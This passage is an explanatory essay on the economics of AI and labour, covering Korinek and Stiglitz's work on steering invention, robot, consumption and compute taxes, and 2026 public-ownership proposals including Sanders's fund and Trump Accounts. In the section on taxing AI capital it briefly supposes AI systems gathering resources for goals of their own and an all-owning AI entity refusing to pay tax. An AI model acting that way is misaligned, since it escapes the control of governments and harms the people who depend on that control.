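A firm choosing between technologies takes wages as given, because its own choice barely affects them. When thousands of firms make the same choice, wages do change, but no single firm has a reason to consider that. If governments could move money from winners to losers at no cost, firms could produce as much as possible and the government could compensate everyone who lost out. But transfers are expensive and often unpopular, so a society may do better to accept slightly less output in return for higher wages.

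The price can be surprisingly low at first. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* includes a model in which firms decide what fraction *A* of all tasks to give to machines. Output is

Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A),

and workers receive the fraction 1 − *A* of it. Suppose that there are 40 units of capital and 60 of labour. Firms left to themselves automate 40 per cent of tasks, which maximises output at 100 and gives workers 60. If they automated only 35 per cent, output would fall to 99.5 but workers would receive 64.7. Holding automation down to 20 per cent would cost far more, because output would drop to 91.3 while workers' income rose only to 73.

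Society can also keep more tasks for people by inventing new ones, without holding back any machine.

Some firms have a reason to choose a less productive technology. If only one employee can do a job, she can bargain for high pay, so her employer may prefer a cruder process that anybody can learn. The 2021 draft gives conveyor belts and the standardised procedures of fast-food restaurants as possible examples. In such cases, steering firms towards more specialised work would raise both productivity and workers' bargaining power.

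### What makes an invention good for workers

Korinek and Stiglitz single out three properties of inventions that favour workers. The first is that the invention complements labour, making people's work more valuable instead of replacing it. The second is that the workers it helps have relatively low incomes, since an extra $1,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. The third is that wages make up a large part of the cost of the goods involved. Wages might account for $80 of an extra $100 spent on childcare, but only $20 if it were spent on electricity.

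Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking adds that AI's effect on demand for labour depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs for each contract. If clients then buy three times as many contracts, lawyers work 50 per cent more hours in total. If clients buy only 20 per cent more, total hours fall by 40 per cent.

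The first property is harder to judge than it sounds. A tool that makes workers more productive seems obviously better for them than a tool that makes machines more productive, but this isn't always true. The 2021 draft uses the same kind of production function as the imaginary economy in the discussion of wages above:

y = [(a_K K)^ρ + (a_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here a_K and a_L are the productivity of capital and labour, and ρ is again 1 − (1/elasticity of substitution). With one unit of each input, the wage is

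w = a_L^ρ × y^(1 − ρ).

Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income. A 1 per cent gain in labour productivity raises output by 0.6 per cent, and the same gain in capital productivity raises it by 0.4 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the labour gain raises the wage by −1 + (2 × 0.6), or 0.2 per cent, and the capital gain raises it by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5, and the labour gain raises the wage by 0.8 per cent and the capital gain by 0.2 per cent.

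| Elasticity of substitution | What improves by 1% | Change in wages | Change in capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Labour productivity | +0.2% | +1.2% |
| 0.5 | Capital productivity | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| 2 | Labour productivity | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| 2 | Capital productivity | +0.2% | +0.7% |

When machines can't easily replace people, making every worker more productive is like adding workers. Machines become scarce relative to labour, so their owners get most of the gain. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines were below 0.4, the labour gain in this example would lower wages. When machines can easily replace people, workers benefit more from improvements in their own productivity.

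Whether an invention is "worker-friendly" depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Korinek and Stiglitz consider it more plausible, on past evidence, that workers and machines are gross complements, meaning that machines can't easily replace workers. In that case, improving machines would do more for wages than an equal improvement in workers' productivity. This complicates the standard example of worker-friendly AI, an assistant that makes a factory worker more productive by guiding them through a difficult job. If AI later makes workers easy to replace, a government that had favoured better machines would have to reverse its policy.

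Better machines never lower wages in this two-input economy, but they can once there is a third input to receive the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2022 version adds scientists, who can work either on making the whole economy more efficient or on automation. Research on general efficiency always raises the wages of other workers, but automation research lowers them if machines replace those workers easily enough.

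### Taxing robots

Korinek and Stiglitz's 2025 version treats a robot as a perfect substitute for a worker. The cost of a robot then caps the wage, as the cost of computing does in Restrepo's model. A tax on robots therefore raises the wage by the amount of the tax, as long as firms use both robots and workers.

Suppose an economy produces goods worth 400√N dollars an hour, where N is the number of workers and robots combined and everything else, such as land and buildings, stays fixed. One more worker or robot adds about 200/√N dollars an hour. With 100 workers and no robots, the wage is $20, and the workers and the owners of the land and buildings each receive $2,000 an hour. If robots become available at $10 an hour, firms add 300 of them. The wage drops to $10, workers' total income falls to $1,000 and the owners' income rises to $4,000.

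A tax of $1 per robot-hour raises the wage to $11 and cuts the number of robots to about 231. If workers also receive the revenue, they gain $331 an hour in total and the owners lose $364. A tax of $10 eliminates all the robots and restores the old wage, but the workers gain $1,000 while the owners lose $2,000. A higher tax has no further effect because no robots remain.

In the model, a planner would impose no robot tax unless an extra dollar for workers counted for more than an extra dollar for owners. Even then, direct transfers would be better if they cost nothing. The government could leave all 300 robots in use and move $1,000 from owners to workers. The workers would have their old income of $2,000 and the owners $3,000, which is $1,000 more than with the $10 tax.

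### When steering stops being worthwhile

This comparison explains the first half of Korinek and Stiglitz's main result, that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. The $1 tax wastes about nine cents of each dollar the owners lose, so it is a better way to help workers than a welfare system that wastes 20 cents of each dollar, but a worse way than one that wastes five.

The second half concerns what happens as technology makes labour less valuable. The benefits of steering rise at first, then decline beyond some threshold. This is because, as wages fall, each extra dollar matters more to workers, but a given percentage increase in wages brings in fewer dollars.

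Suppose steering can raise wages by 5 per cent, and each worker also has $10,000 a year from other sources. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of the worker's total income (economists often assume something like this). The table sets the value of a dollar at 1 for a worker whose wage is $40,000.

| Annual wage | Extra pay | Value of each extra dollar | Total benefit |
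|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| $10,000 | $500 | 6.3 | 3,125 |
| $1,000 | $50 | 20.7 | 1,033 |

At a wage of $1,000, a cash payment of $500 would do about ten times as much good as the pay rise. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want policy to shift towards redistribution beyond the threshold. Labour's share of national income had changed little by 2026, so if labour is losing value at all, rich countries have probably not yet reached the threshold, and steering is still becoming more valuable.

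Steering still has some role when wages stop mattering, because people also get friends, status and a sense of purpose from work. In the 2021 draft, firms give these benefits too little weight because wages don't fully reflect them. The more income people receive without working, the more inventors should aim to make work enjoyable or improve people's lives outside it. In Korinek's article, steering is mainly a way to keep wages up while governments build other ways to distribute income, which can easily take longer than developing the technology that makes them necessary.

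### The case for redirecting AI now

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, think that companies are already steering AI, mostly in the wrong direction. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgement and help them learn skills faster, but that firms and developers underinvest in these uses. They blame misaligned incentives, research that tends to continue along established paths, and a widespread belief that automation is the natural goal. MIT Sloan likewise reports that companies often adopt AI to do existing work faster, more cheaply or with fewer people.

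Acemoglu and colleagues divide technical change into five kinds. It can make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. They regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers, because it produces demand for expertise that nobody needed before. Aviation, for example, created the job of air traffic controller. Tools that spread expertise have mixed effects. Satellite navigation let newcomers work as drivers, but it made experienced drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable.

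*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) presents rough estimates suggesting that markets substantially misdirect invention in industrial automation, health care and energy. Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots had lasting negative effects on jobs and wages in American manufacturing communities. That is evidence that automation can hurt workers in particular places, but it doesn't show that AI will have the same effect.

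The simplest remedy is to stop taxing labour more heavily than machinery. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $110 when a machine does. If taxes add 25 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of machinery, the employer pays $125 for the person and $115.50 for the machine, so it automates the task even though the machine uses more resources. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists equal taxation of labour and capital among Acemoglu's proposals, along with research subsidies for AI that complements people and changes in professional norms.

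The 2026 paper's nine policy directions also include investment in health care and education, antitrust enforcement, and intellectual property rights in workers' expertise. Such rights could let a skilled worker charge a company that trains an AI system on her work.

Developers' own tests also affect the direction of invention. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says that benchmarks, leaderboards and publication norms influence AI research, though economic models seldom include them. A benchmark that scores an AI system working alone encourages developers to automate work. Measuring how well a nurse or an electrician performs with the system's help would encourage them to build products that assist workers, but such tests would cost more to run.

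### Whether anyone can tell which inventions to encourage

The economist Joshua Gans also wants more equal incomes but doubts that "pro-worker AI" is a clear enough goal to pursue. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he writes that he doesn't know what the term means and isn't sure that anyone does. The wage example partly supports him, because the same improvement can be the better or the worse choice for workers, depending on an elasticity that economists struggle to measure.

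Predicting an invention's effects is harder still. Korinek's memo offers Uber and Lyft as examples of inventions that increase the demand for labour. His 2021 draft with Stiglitz suggests that such apps reduced drivers' earnings because they let each driver complete more trips, which apparently increased the supply of driving faster than the demand for it. If a specialist can reach both conclusions about an existing product, an official judging a research proposal is unlikely to do better.

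Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the effects of an invention are hard to predict. They reply that inventors often know more than officials, and that a government could promise in advance to tax or reward inventions once their effects are clear. Taxing labour and capital equally avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to classify inventions.

General-purpose AI is difficult to direct through invention because the same model can assist workers or replace them. A language model that explains a contract to a junior lawyer can also draft the contract without a lawyer, and records of the lawyer's corrections could help train a model to do the work without her. Steering general-purpose AI therefore means influencing how employers use it more than what developers invent. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides some evidence that use matters, since young people's employment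 fell mainly where AI replaces workers' effort instead of assisting it.

A tax on use requires the government to know how much each firm automates. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) expects this to become easier as purchases of AI leave records, but a firm may use the same AI subscription to train apprentices or to replace them. Marginal Revolution's *Should we tax robots* (2017) points out that employers might also respond to a robot tax by using more natural resources instead of hiring workers, and asks whether a wage subsidy would be better. In the robot example, a subsidy would leave all 300 robots at work, but the government would have to pay for it.

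One country also can't steer invention very far alone. If it taxes AI bookkeeping, its firms can buy the service from a country that doesn't. Hospitals and schools face this problem much less because they serve people nearby, and governments already pay for much of what they do. A public health service could, for instance, buy tools that help nurses take on more difficult work. This makes health care and education better places to start than manufacturing or software.

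### Robot taxes in theory and in practice

Economists have found other reasons to tax automation, some of them temporary. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that when a company replaces its staff, it keeps the savings, but other firms bear most of the loss in sales as the laid-off workers spend less. A tax equal to the other firms' loss would make the company take it into account. The revenue could pay for retraining, and the tax could fall as more displaced workers found jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a similar finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that the best robot tax declines to zero as displaced workers retire and younger ones choose occupations knowing what machines can do. That reasoning is less reassuring if AI keeps learning new occupations faster than people can train for them.

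A tax on AI may also become useful later than a tax on robots. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests this could happen soon.

The best-known attempt to put any of this into practice is South Korea's so-called robot tax, which is actually a cut to a subsidy. Companies could deduct part of their spending on automation equipment from their tax bills, and in 2017 the government moved to reduce the deduction by up to two percentage points. For a company whose deduction fell from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the net cost of a $100,000 robot rose from $97,000 to $99,000. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reports that an empirical study found the policy to be a potentially cost-effective way to create jobs. This is encouraging, but the finding concerns a small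 change in the price of industrial equipment. A 2 per cent increase in the cost of AI would hardly affect a company's decision whether to replace a $50,000 employee with $5,000 of AI.

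## Taxes, dividends and public ownership

Modern governments rely mainly on taxes on wages and, to a lesser extent, on taxes on spending. If AI lowers labour's share of income, revenue from wage taxes will shrink relative to the economy just as more people need support. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes could replace it.

They first calculate the most that any tax on wages could raise. As a fraction of national output, it is

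λ/(1 + ελ),

where λ is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when a tax takes more of their pay. Suppose ε is 0.5, so that a 10 per cent fall in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 per cent. At a labour share of 60 per cent, the maximum is 46 per cent of output. At a labour share of 20 per cent it is only 18 per cent, and the government would have to tax wages at 91 per cent to get it. American taxes of all kinds now bring in about 25 per cent of output, so by then no wage tax could support a government of the present relative size.

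The government's revenue could still rise in absolute terms. In the earlier example, where AI triples national income and wages rise from 60 to 90, a 30 per cent tax on wages brings in 27 instead of 18. But that revenue falls from 18 per cent of national income to 9 per cent, so public services and benefits would fall behind what the owners of capital can afford.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the machines produce, and the best source of revenue is a tax on consumption. With a 25 per cent sales tax, $100 buys only $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. The tax therefore works like a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth, and it keeps raising revenue when wages disappear.

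A constant sales tax also doesn't penalise saving. Someone who puts the $100 aside for a year at 5 per cent can then buy $84 worth of goods, 5 per cent more than they could buy today. If the government instead takes 40 per cent of the return on savings, the saver earns 3 per cent a year, and after 30 years has $243 instead of $432. People who face such a tax have less reason to save, so the economy ends up with fewer machines. Korinek and Lockwood therefore separate the normal return on capital, which investors need before they will invest, from economic rent.

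Consumption taxes are thought to hurt the poor, who spend nearly everything they earn, so Korinek and Lockwood would return the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. At a 25 per cent rate, a person who buys $20,000 worth of goods in a year pays $5,000 in tax and is better off if the payment is larger than that, while a person who buys $1 million worth pays $250,000. In their model of an economy without wages, the government can bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it likes by raising the rate far enough.

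Real governments would run into trouble long before that. High rates push people towards black markets and doing things for themselves. For example, the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but doesn't apply to washing dishes by hand. The waste from these changes in behavior tends to grow with the square of the rate, so tripling the rate makes the waste about nine times as large. Once a consumption tax has reached its practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood also accept some tax on the normal return to capital.

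They would tax rents much more heavily, because an owner would keep supplying the asset without them. A tax on bare land, for example, doesn't reduce the amount of land. But rent is hard to recognise. Suppose ten start-ups invest $1 billion each, nine fail and one earns $15 billion. The winner seems to have made $14 billion in rent, but investors across all ten gained only $5 billion. If the government takes 90 per cent of the winner's apparent rent, those investors get back only $2.4 billion of the $10 billion they put in, and nobody will want to fund the next ten. A tax that also refunded part of the losers' losses would avoid this, but it would be hard to run.

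### Harvesting the capital of AI systems

A consumption tax brings in little if people consume little of what AI produces. This could happen if a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest, or if AI systems gather resources for goals of their own. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax AI capital directly, including its normal return.

They imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy, and treat the tax as a problem of harvesting. Someone who fells too many trees this year will have a smaller forest for ever after. Let τ be the fraction of the AI entity's capital that the government takes each year and hands to people. Whatever remains goes on growing. Suppose that people value each proportional increase in their consumption equally, and that they count next year's wellbeing at β times this year's. Their total wellbeing then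 depends on the tax through

ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] ln(1 − τ).

The first term is the benefit of taking more every year, and the second is the loss from having less capital in all later years. The sum is highest when τ = 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future. Economists commonly put this rate at about 4 per cent a year, so the best tax is also about 4 per cent.

The answer doesn't depend on how fast AI capital grows. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people in the future richer, so extra consumption benefits them less. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. The table shows what people would receive if AI capital starts at 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax.

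| Yearly tax | Received in the first year | Ten years later | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 6.7 | 38 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 20 | 81 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25 | 49 |
| 20% | 24 | 16 | 11 |

This tax falls on the whole stock of capital plus the year's output, so it is much heavier than a 4 per cent tax on profit. If capital of 100 earns a profit of 20 in the first year, the tax takes 4.8, which is 24 per cent of the profit. If the capital earned 5 per cent a year, the same tax would take 84 per cent of the profit.

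The 4 per cent figure also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Korinek and Lockwood consider a faster decline more realistic, which would justify taxing more now. With standard values and the growth rate in the table, the best tax is then about 11 per cent.

The biggest assumption is that a government could tax an entity that owns the entire economy. An AI system with that much power might refuse to pay. But the result is also useful for thinking about public funds. By the same calculation, a government or charity that runs obedient AI systems for everyone's benefit should pay out about 4 per cent of its capital each year and reinvest the rest.

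### Taxing the scarce hardware

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the same instruments but favour different ones. They distinguish AI software from the hardware it runs on. Software can copy itself almost instantly until it fills every available chip and robot. After that, more software is of little use without more hardware, so hardware is scarce and its owners collect most of the income.

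Suppose that hardware and thinking, by people or software, each receive half of all income, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the supply of thinking grows ninefold while hardware stays the same, hardware's share of income rises to 90 per cent, and if it grows 99-fold, to 99 per cent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that, in the long run, only policies that spread ownership of such hardware, or the income from it, can do much about inequality.

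They rate a token tax, a charge on the text and other output of AI models, as the least effective policy. At first it might reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because ownership of leading AI models is so concentrated. But its effect fades as software's share of income falls towards zero. Taxes on land and energy work better, since nobody can move land abroad and meters already measure electricity. But natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income today, so these taxes might raise little for a long time.

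The result holds only if the supply of thinking keeps growing faster than the supply of hardware. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, and in that case each would keep a constant share of income instead of all income going to hardware. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing for a period when chips and robots are scarce than for the distant future.

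They also discuss a proposal from *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. Governments would cap the total production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a citizen's dividend. This resembles a tax on capital that funds a basic income, but it would be harder to evade because companies would have to buy the permits before building anything.

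### Why the two papers disagree

Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens during the first stage, but only for final consumers, because a bakery that pays extra for AI bookkeeping may go back to a worse method. They would mostly leave taxes on compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) and on robots until the second stage. Growiec and colleagues rank taxes on compute and robots near the top and token taxes at the bottom.

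Part of the conflict comes from how the papers treat saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, people decide how much to save, so taxing compute now means less compute later. Growiec and colleagues leave people's preferences unspecified and assume that households will save enough to keep the economy growing. Leaving out the effect of taxes on saving makes capital taxes look better.

The papers also mean different things by inequality. Suppose an owner earns $100 million from capital and spends $10 million on goods. A 25 per cent consumption tax collects $2.5 million, while a capital income tax at the same rate collects $25 million. Growiec and colleagues measure how unequal incomes are, so they see the consumption tax as the weaker instrument. Korinek and Lockwood care about what people consume, and the consumption tax will reach the rest of her money whenever she or her heirs spend it. Their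 focus on consumption is reasonable if wealth is only a means of buying things, but wealth can also give its owner influence even before she spends it.

Korinek and Lockwood also mean something different by a token tax than Growiec and colleagues do. Theirs is a kind of sales tax on people who use AI, so it raises money for as long as people buy AI services. The tax Growiec and colleagues describe reduces the income of whoever owns the software, so it raises little once that income is small.

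The disagreement narrows if the owners never spend most of their wealth. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax compute in their second stage, and one of their examples of that stage is a world in which a few people own the hardware and reinvest nearly all they earn. So the choice depends partly on what the owners do with their money, which a government could observe.

In the meantime, a tax on chip makers' rents suits both arguments. If chip makers earn far more than they need to keep making chips, taxing the excess reaches the income from scarce hardware without discouraging production. A general tax on compute would also slow AI down. Korinek and Lockwood count the lost investment as a cost and set aside any other effects on behaviour, but people who want to pace AI development might see the slowdown as a benefit.

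### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital is necessary to contain inequality. Two common objections are that it would weaken investment and that capital would move to wherever taxes are lowest.

How much a tax on the return to capital weakens investment depends on the rate. In the imaginary economy used above to discuss wages, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, capital always earns at least 16 per cent a year. If investors need 10 per cent, the dividing line is a tax of 37.5 per cent of the return. A tax of 30 per cent leaves them at least 11.2 per cent, so they keep adding machines for ever. With a tax of 50 per cent, they stop when the stock of capital has grown 36-fold. Output is then nine times its original level, and the tax brings in 3.6 times the original output. People could be extremely well off, but the economy would stop growing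 when it might have grown without limit under a lower tax.

The tax would have to be worldwide to prevent capital flight. If one country takes half the return on data centres and its neighbour takes nothing, investors will build next door even if electricity costs more there. Growiec and colleagues mention that a single country could limit the problem by basing a company's contribution on its sales in that country instead of on where it keeps its machines. This would help because a company can move its data centres more easily than its customers.

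### Paying people or giving them shares

A tax only raises money, and a government still has to choose how to distribute it. A universal basic income pays everyone the same sum at regular intervals. Growiec and colleagues describe it as neutral for inequality until one specifies how it is funded, because an equal payment leaves the gap between any two incomes unchanged. But its effect on inequality depends on the measure used. If one person has 10 and another has 90, giving each 50 leaves the gap at 80 but halves the Gini coefficient, from 0.4 to 0.2. Growiec and colleagues are right that the source of the money matters a great deal, since a basic income funded by taxes on wages would do little to share the income from capital.

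A fixed payment would also shrink relative to average income as the economy grew. A basic income of $10,000 is an eighth of the average income when that average is $80,000, but an eightieth if the average rises to $800,000. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie the payment to total income from capital. They expect the owners of capital to lobby against this link.

Universal basic capital gives every person a stake in productive assets, so everyone automatically earns more when the assets do. Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry.

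A rule against selling also prevents people from using their shares to pay for an operation or start a business, and it ties their wealth to whichever companies the government chose. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state holds the shares for everybody, avoids the risk that individuals will sell, but officials control the voting rights and choose the investments.

Companies can also adopt a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. Suppose a company promises half of any profit above 1 per cent of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would give away $400 billion, or about $50 for every person on Earth. If the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a year, the promise has an expected cost of only $4 billion, so it is much easier to make now than after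 the profits arrive.

| Instrument | What it does | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Pays everyone the same sum regularly | It is simple and reaches people with no savings. | It needs a source of money and shrinks in relative terms unless it grows with the economy. |
| Universal basic capital | Gives each person a stake in productive assets | Payments rise automatically with income from capital. | Someone has to give up the assets, and people may sell them. |
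| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns shares for the public | The public gains if AI companies do well. | The state profits from companies that it should regulate. |
| Windfall clause | A company promises part of any extreme profits | It costs the company little today. | It is voluntary and may never pay anything. |
| Compute tax | Charges the owners of chips and data centres | It reaches the income from scarce hardware. | It discourages investment, which may move abroad. |
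| Token tax | Charges for the output of AI models | Governments can add it to existing sales taxes. | It raises little if AI output becomes almost free. |

Korinek and Lockwood see public funds, windfall clauses and universal basic capital as a kind of insurance, since nobody knows how much AI will change the economy. If it changes little, the shares bring in little, but people still have their wages. If machines take over most work, the shares should become very valuable just as revenue from wage taxes falls. They recommend building up such stakes early, because the insurance is cheapest before anyone knows which will happen.

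### Sanders's plan to take half

The largest proposal of 2026 is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate on 18 June. A one-time tax of 50 per cent, paid in shares, would make the public half-owner of the country's largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each one's stake in the company would halve.

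The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to a summary by the American Action Forum, which opposes the plan, it covers AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, and would override company rules on issuing new shares. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

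In Korinek and Lockwood's terms, this is a tax on existing capital, which in theory is the least harmful kind because it can't reduce investment that has already been made. But it works only if investors believe the government will never repeat it. If they see a 20 per cent chance of a second 50 per cent tax, they expect to lose a tenth of whatever they invest from now on. Korinek and Lockwood regard this fear of expropriation as the main reason such taxes are impractical.

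Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the companies' AI businesses would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported spring valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, together about 13 per cent of that total. Most of the rest would have to come from chip makers and from companies such as Google that also have other businesses. People can disagree about how much of Google's value comes from AI, and Google would surely argue for a low figure.

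The bill sets the yearly payout at 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. At the harvesting model's 4 per cent rate, each person would get about $820. If the seizure led investors to value the companies 30 per cent lower, the payment under the bill would fall to about $720.

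A more basic problem is that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, as a blogger who writes as Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. To pay out 5 per cent a year, the fund would have to sell shares, and it would lose votes with each sale. He concludes that the government can't keep using the same shares both to control the companies and to pay its citizens.

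He is right about the votes, but the payments could last. Suppose the shares gain 8 per cent a year and the fund sells 5 per cent of its holding annually. The holding's value still grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and so do the payments, but the fund's stake in the companies falls from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent after 14 years. A government that mainly wanted control could pass a law instead, without owning anything.

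Ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. If a safety rule would reduce a company's value by $100 billion, a government with a half share loses $50 billion by adopting it. Sanders wants the commission to be able to slow AI down, but every slowdown could reduce the cheques that voters receive. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government wouldn't owe anyone money, but the public's shares would lose value too.

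### Ideas from the White House

President Trump has also supported public ownership, though in far less detail. In early June 2026 he told reporters that the public should become partners in AI, saying "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump's government already had stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. In an October interview that Cameron quotes, Trump still said only that he might do it.

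Later that month, Trump proposed a different payment, writing that companies building data centres should pay a "dividend" to the surrounding community or the people in it. The investor Peter Diamandis reports in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) that Trump named no amount and had issued no order. A local payment of this kind would help towns that put up with the noise and the demand for electricity, but most people don't live near a data centre.

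The part of the administration's policy already in place is a savings scheme for children. The government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and private donors can add to the accounts. In December 2025, the computer company founder Michael Dell gave $6.25 billion to put $250 into the account of each of 25 million children. In October 2026, Elon Musk promised one share of his company SpaceX for every American child. By the end of November, he had increased the promise to two shares for every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026).

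This is universal basic capital on a very small scale. SpaceX shares cost about $146 in October, so two were worth $292. If a newborn's $1,292 earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $3,100 at the age of 18. The accounts matter less for the money now in them than for giving the government a way to distribute shares to a large part of the population. Diamandis notes that it has automatically enrolled more than 60 million children. Adults would still need a similar system.

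### What the companies have offered

AI companies have floated ideas of their own, and Cameron cites an industrial policy document from OpenAI and a policy essay by Anthropic's Amodei as examples. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that the stake under discussion was 5 per cent of OpenAI. Cameron adds that OpenAI wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, and that a later news report said Altman had rejected the plan in private. No transfer has taken place.

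A company might make such an offer to protect itself. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned 5 per cent of OpenAI would have some reason to rescue it in a crisis, though much less than one that owned half.

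Anthropic announced its own Public Benefit Fund in October, shortly before it filed to go public. As Diamandis describes the terms, the company will put in 5 per cent of its shares if stockholders approve. The board can choose to add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. The company has already committed $200 million to research on how AI affects jobs.

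Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reports. Counting both these pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations, Diamandis estimates that about a fifth of the company is meant for the public good. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that one of the co-founders was planning a large gift to Trump Accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). The founders may not keep their pledges, and even if they do, they will choose the causes. Money for medical research may do more good than small cheques to everybody, but it doesn't replace anyone's wages.

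### How much money this is

Before its listing, reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so 5 per cent of it would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion. Diamandis compares this to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which held $91.9 billion in June 2026 and was built up from oil revenue over half a century. But Alaska has about 740,000 people, so its fund comes to about $124,000 per person. Divided among everyone in the United States, the same amount would be about $270 each.

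The table assumes each pool of shares pays out 4 per cent of its value a year, which none of the companies has promised to do. The SpaceX figures are per child.

| Pool of shares | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SpaceX shares for every American child | $21 billion | $292 | $12 |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI at its March valuation | $43 billion | $125 | $5 |
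| 5 per cent of Anthropic | $75–100 billion | $220–290 | $9–12 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

Americans earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025. Even the $350 billion that Sanders's fund would pay out under the bill equals only about eight days of those earnings. Diamandis calculates that giving each adult $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion. A fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would need $54 trillion to do this, nearly eight times as much as Sanders hopes to collect.

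Diamandis still prefers shares to cash payments, because shares compound and people spend cash. But shares compound only if their returns are reinvested. A fund that earns 7 per cent a year doubles in about 24 years if it pays out 4 per cent, but doesn't grow if it pays out all 7. Its owners face the same choice between present and future as the government in the harvesting model.

Growth could also make these stakes worth much more. If AI companies became twenty times as valuable, 5 per cent of Anthropic would still pay each American only $180 to $240 a year. Sanders's fund would pay each about $16,400, which would support a family, though land and other scarce things might also cost more by then.

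Taxes would raise far more than the companies' gifts, and the government would not have to own anything. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If AI doubled that and the government collected a tenth of the increase, it could pay every American about $8,800 a year. A tenth is well below the 25 per cent of output that the country already collects in taxes, so the economy could easily afford the payment if the government could tax the new income wherever it went.

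## Whether those who gain the most would have to share

Even if the economy could easily afford to pay everyone, somebody would have to make the owners of AI hand over the money. A pessimistic argument, which Dean Ball's essay touched on, holds that people will lose the means to insist:

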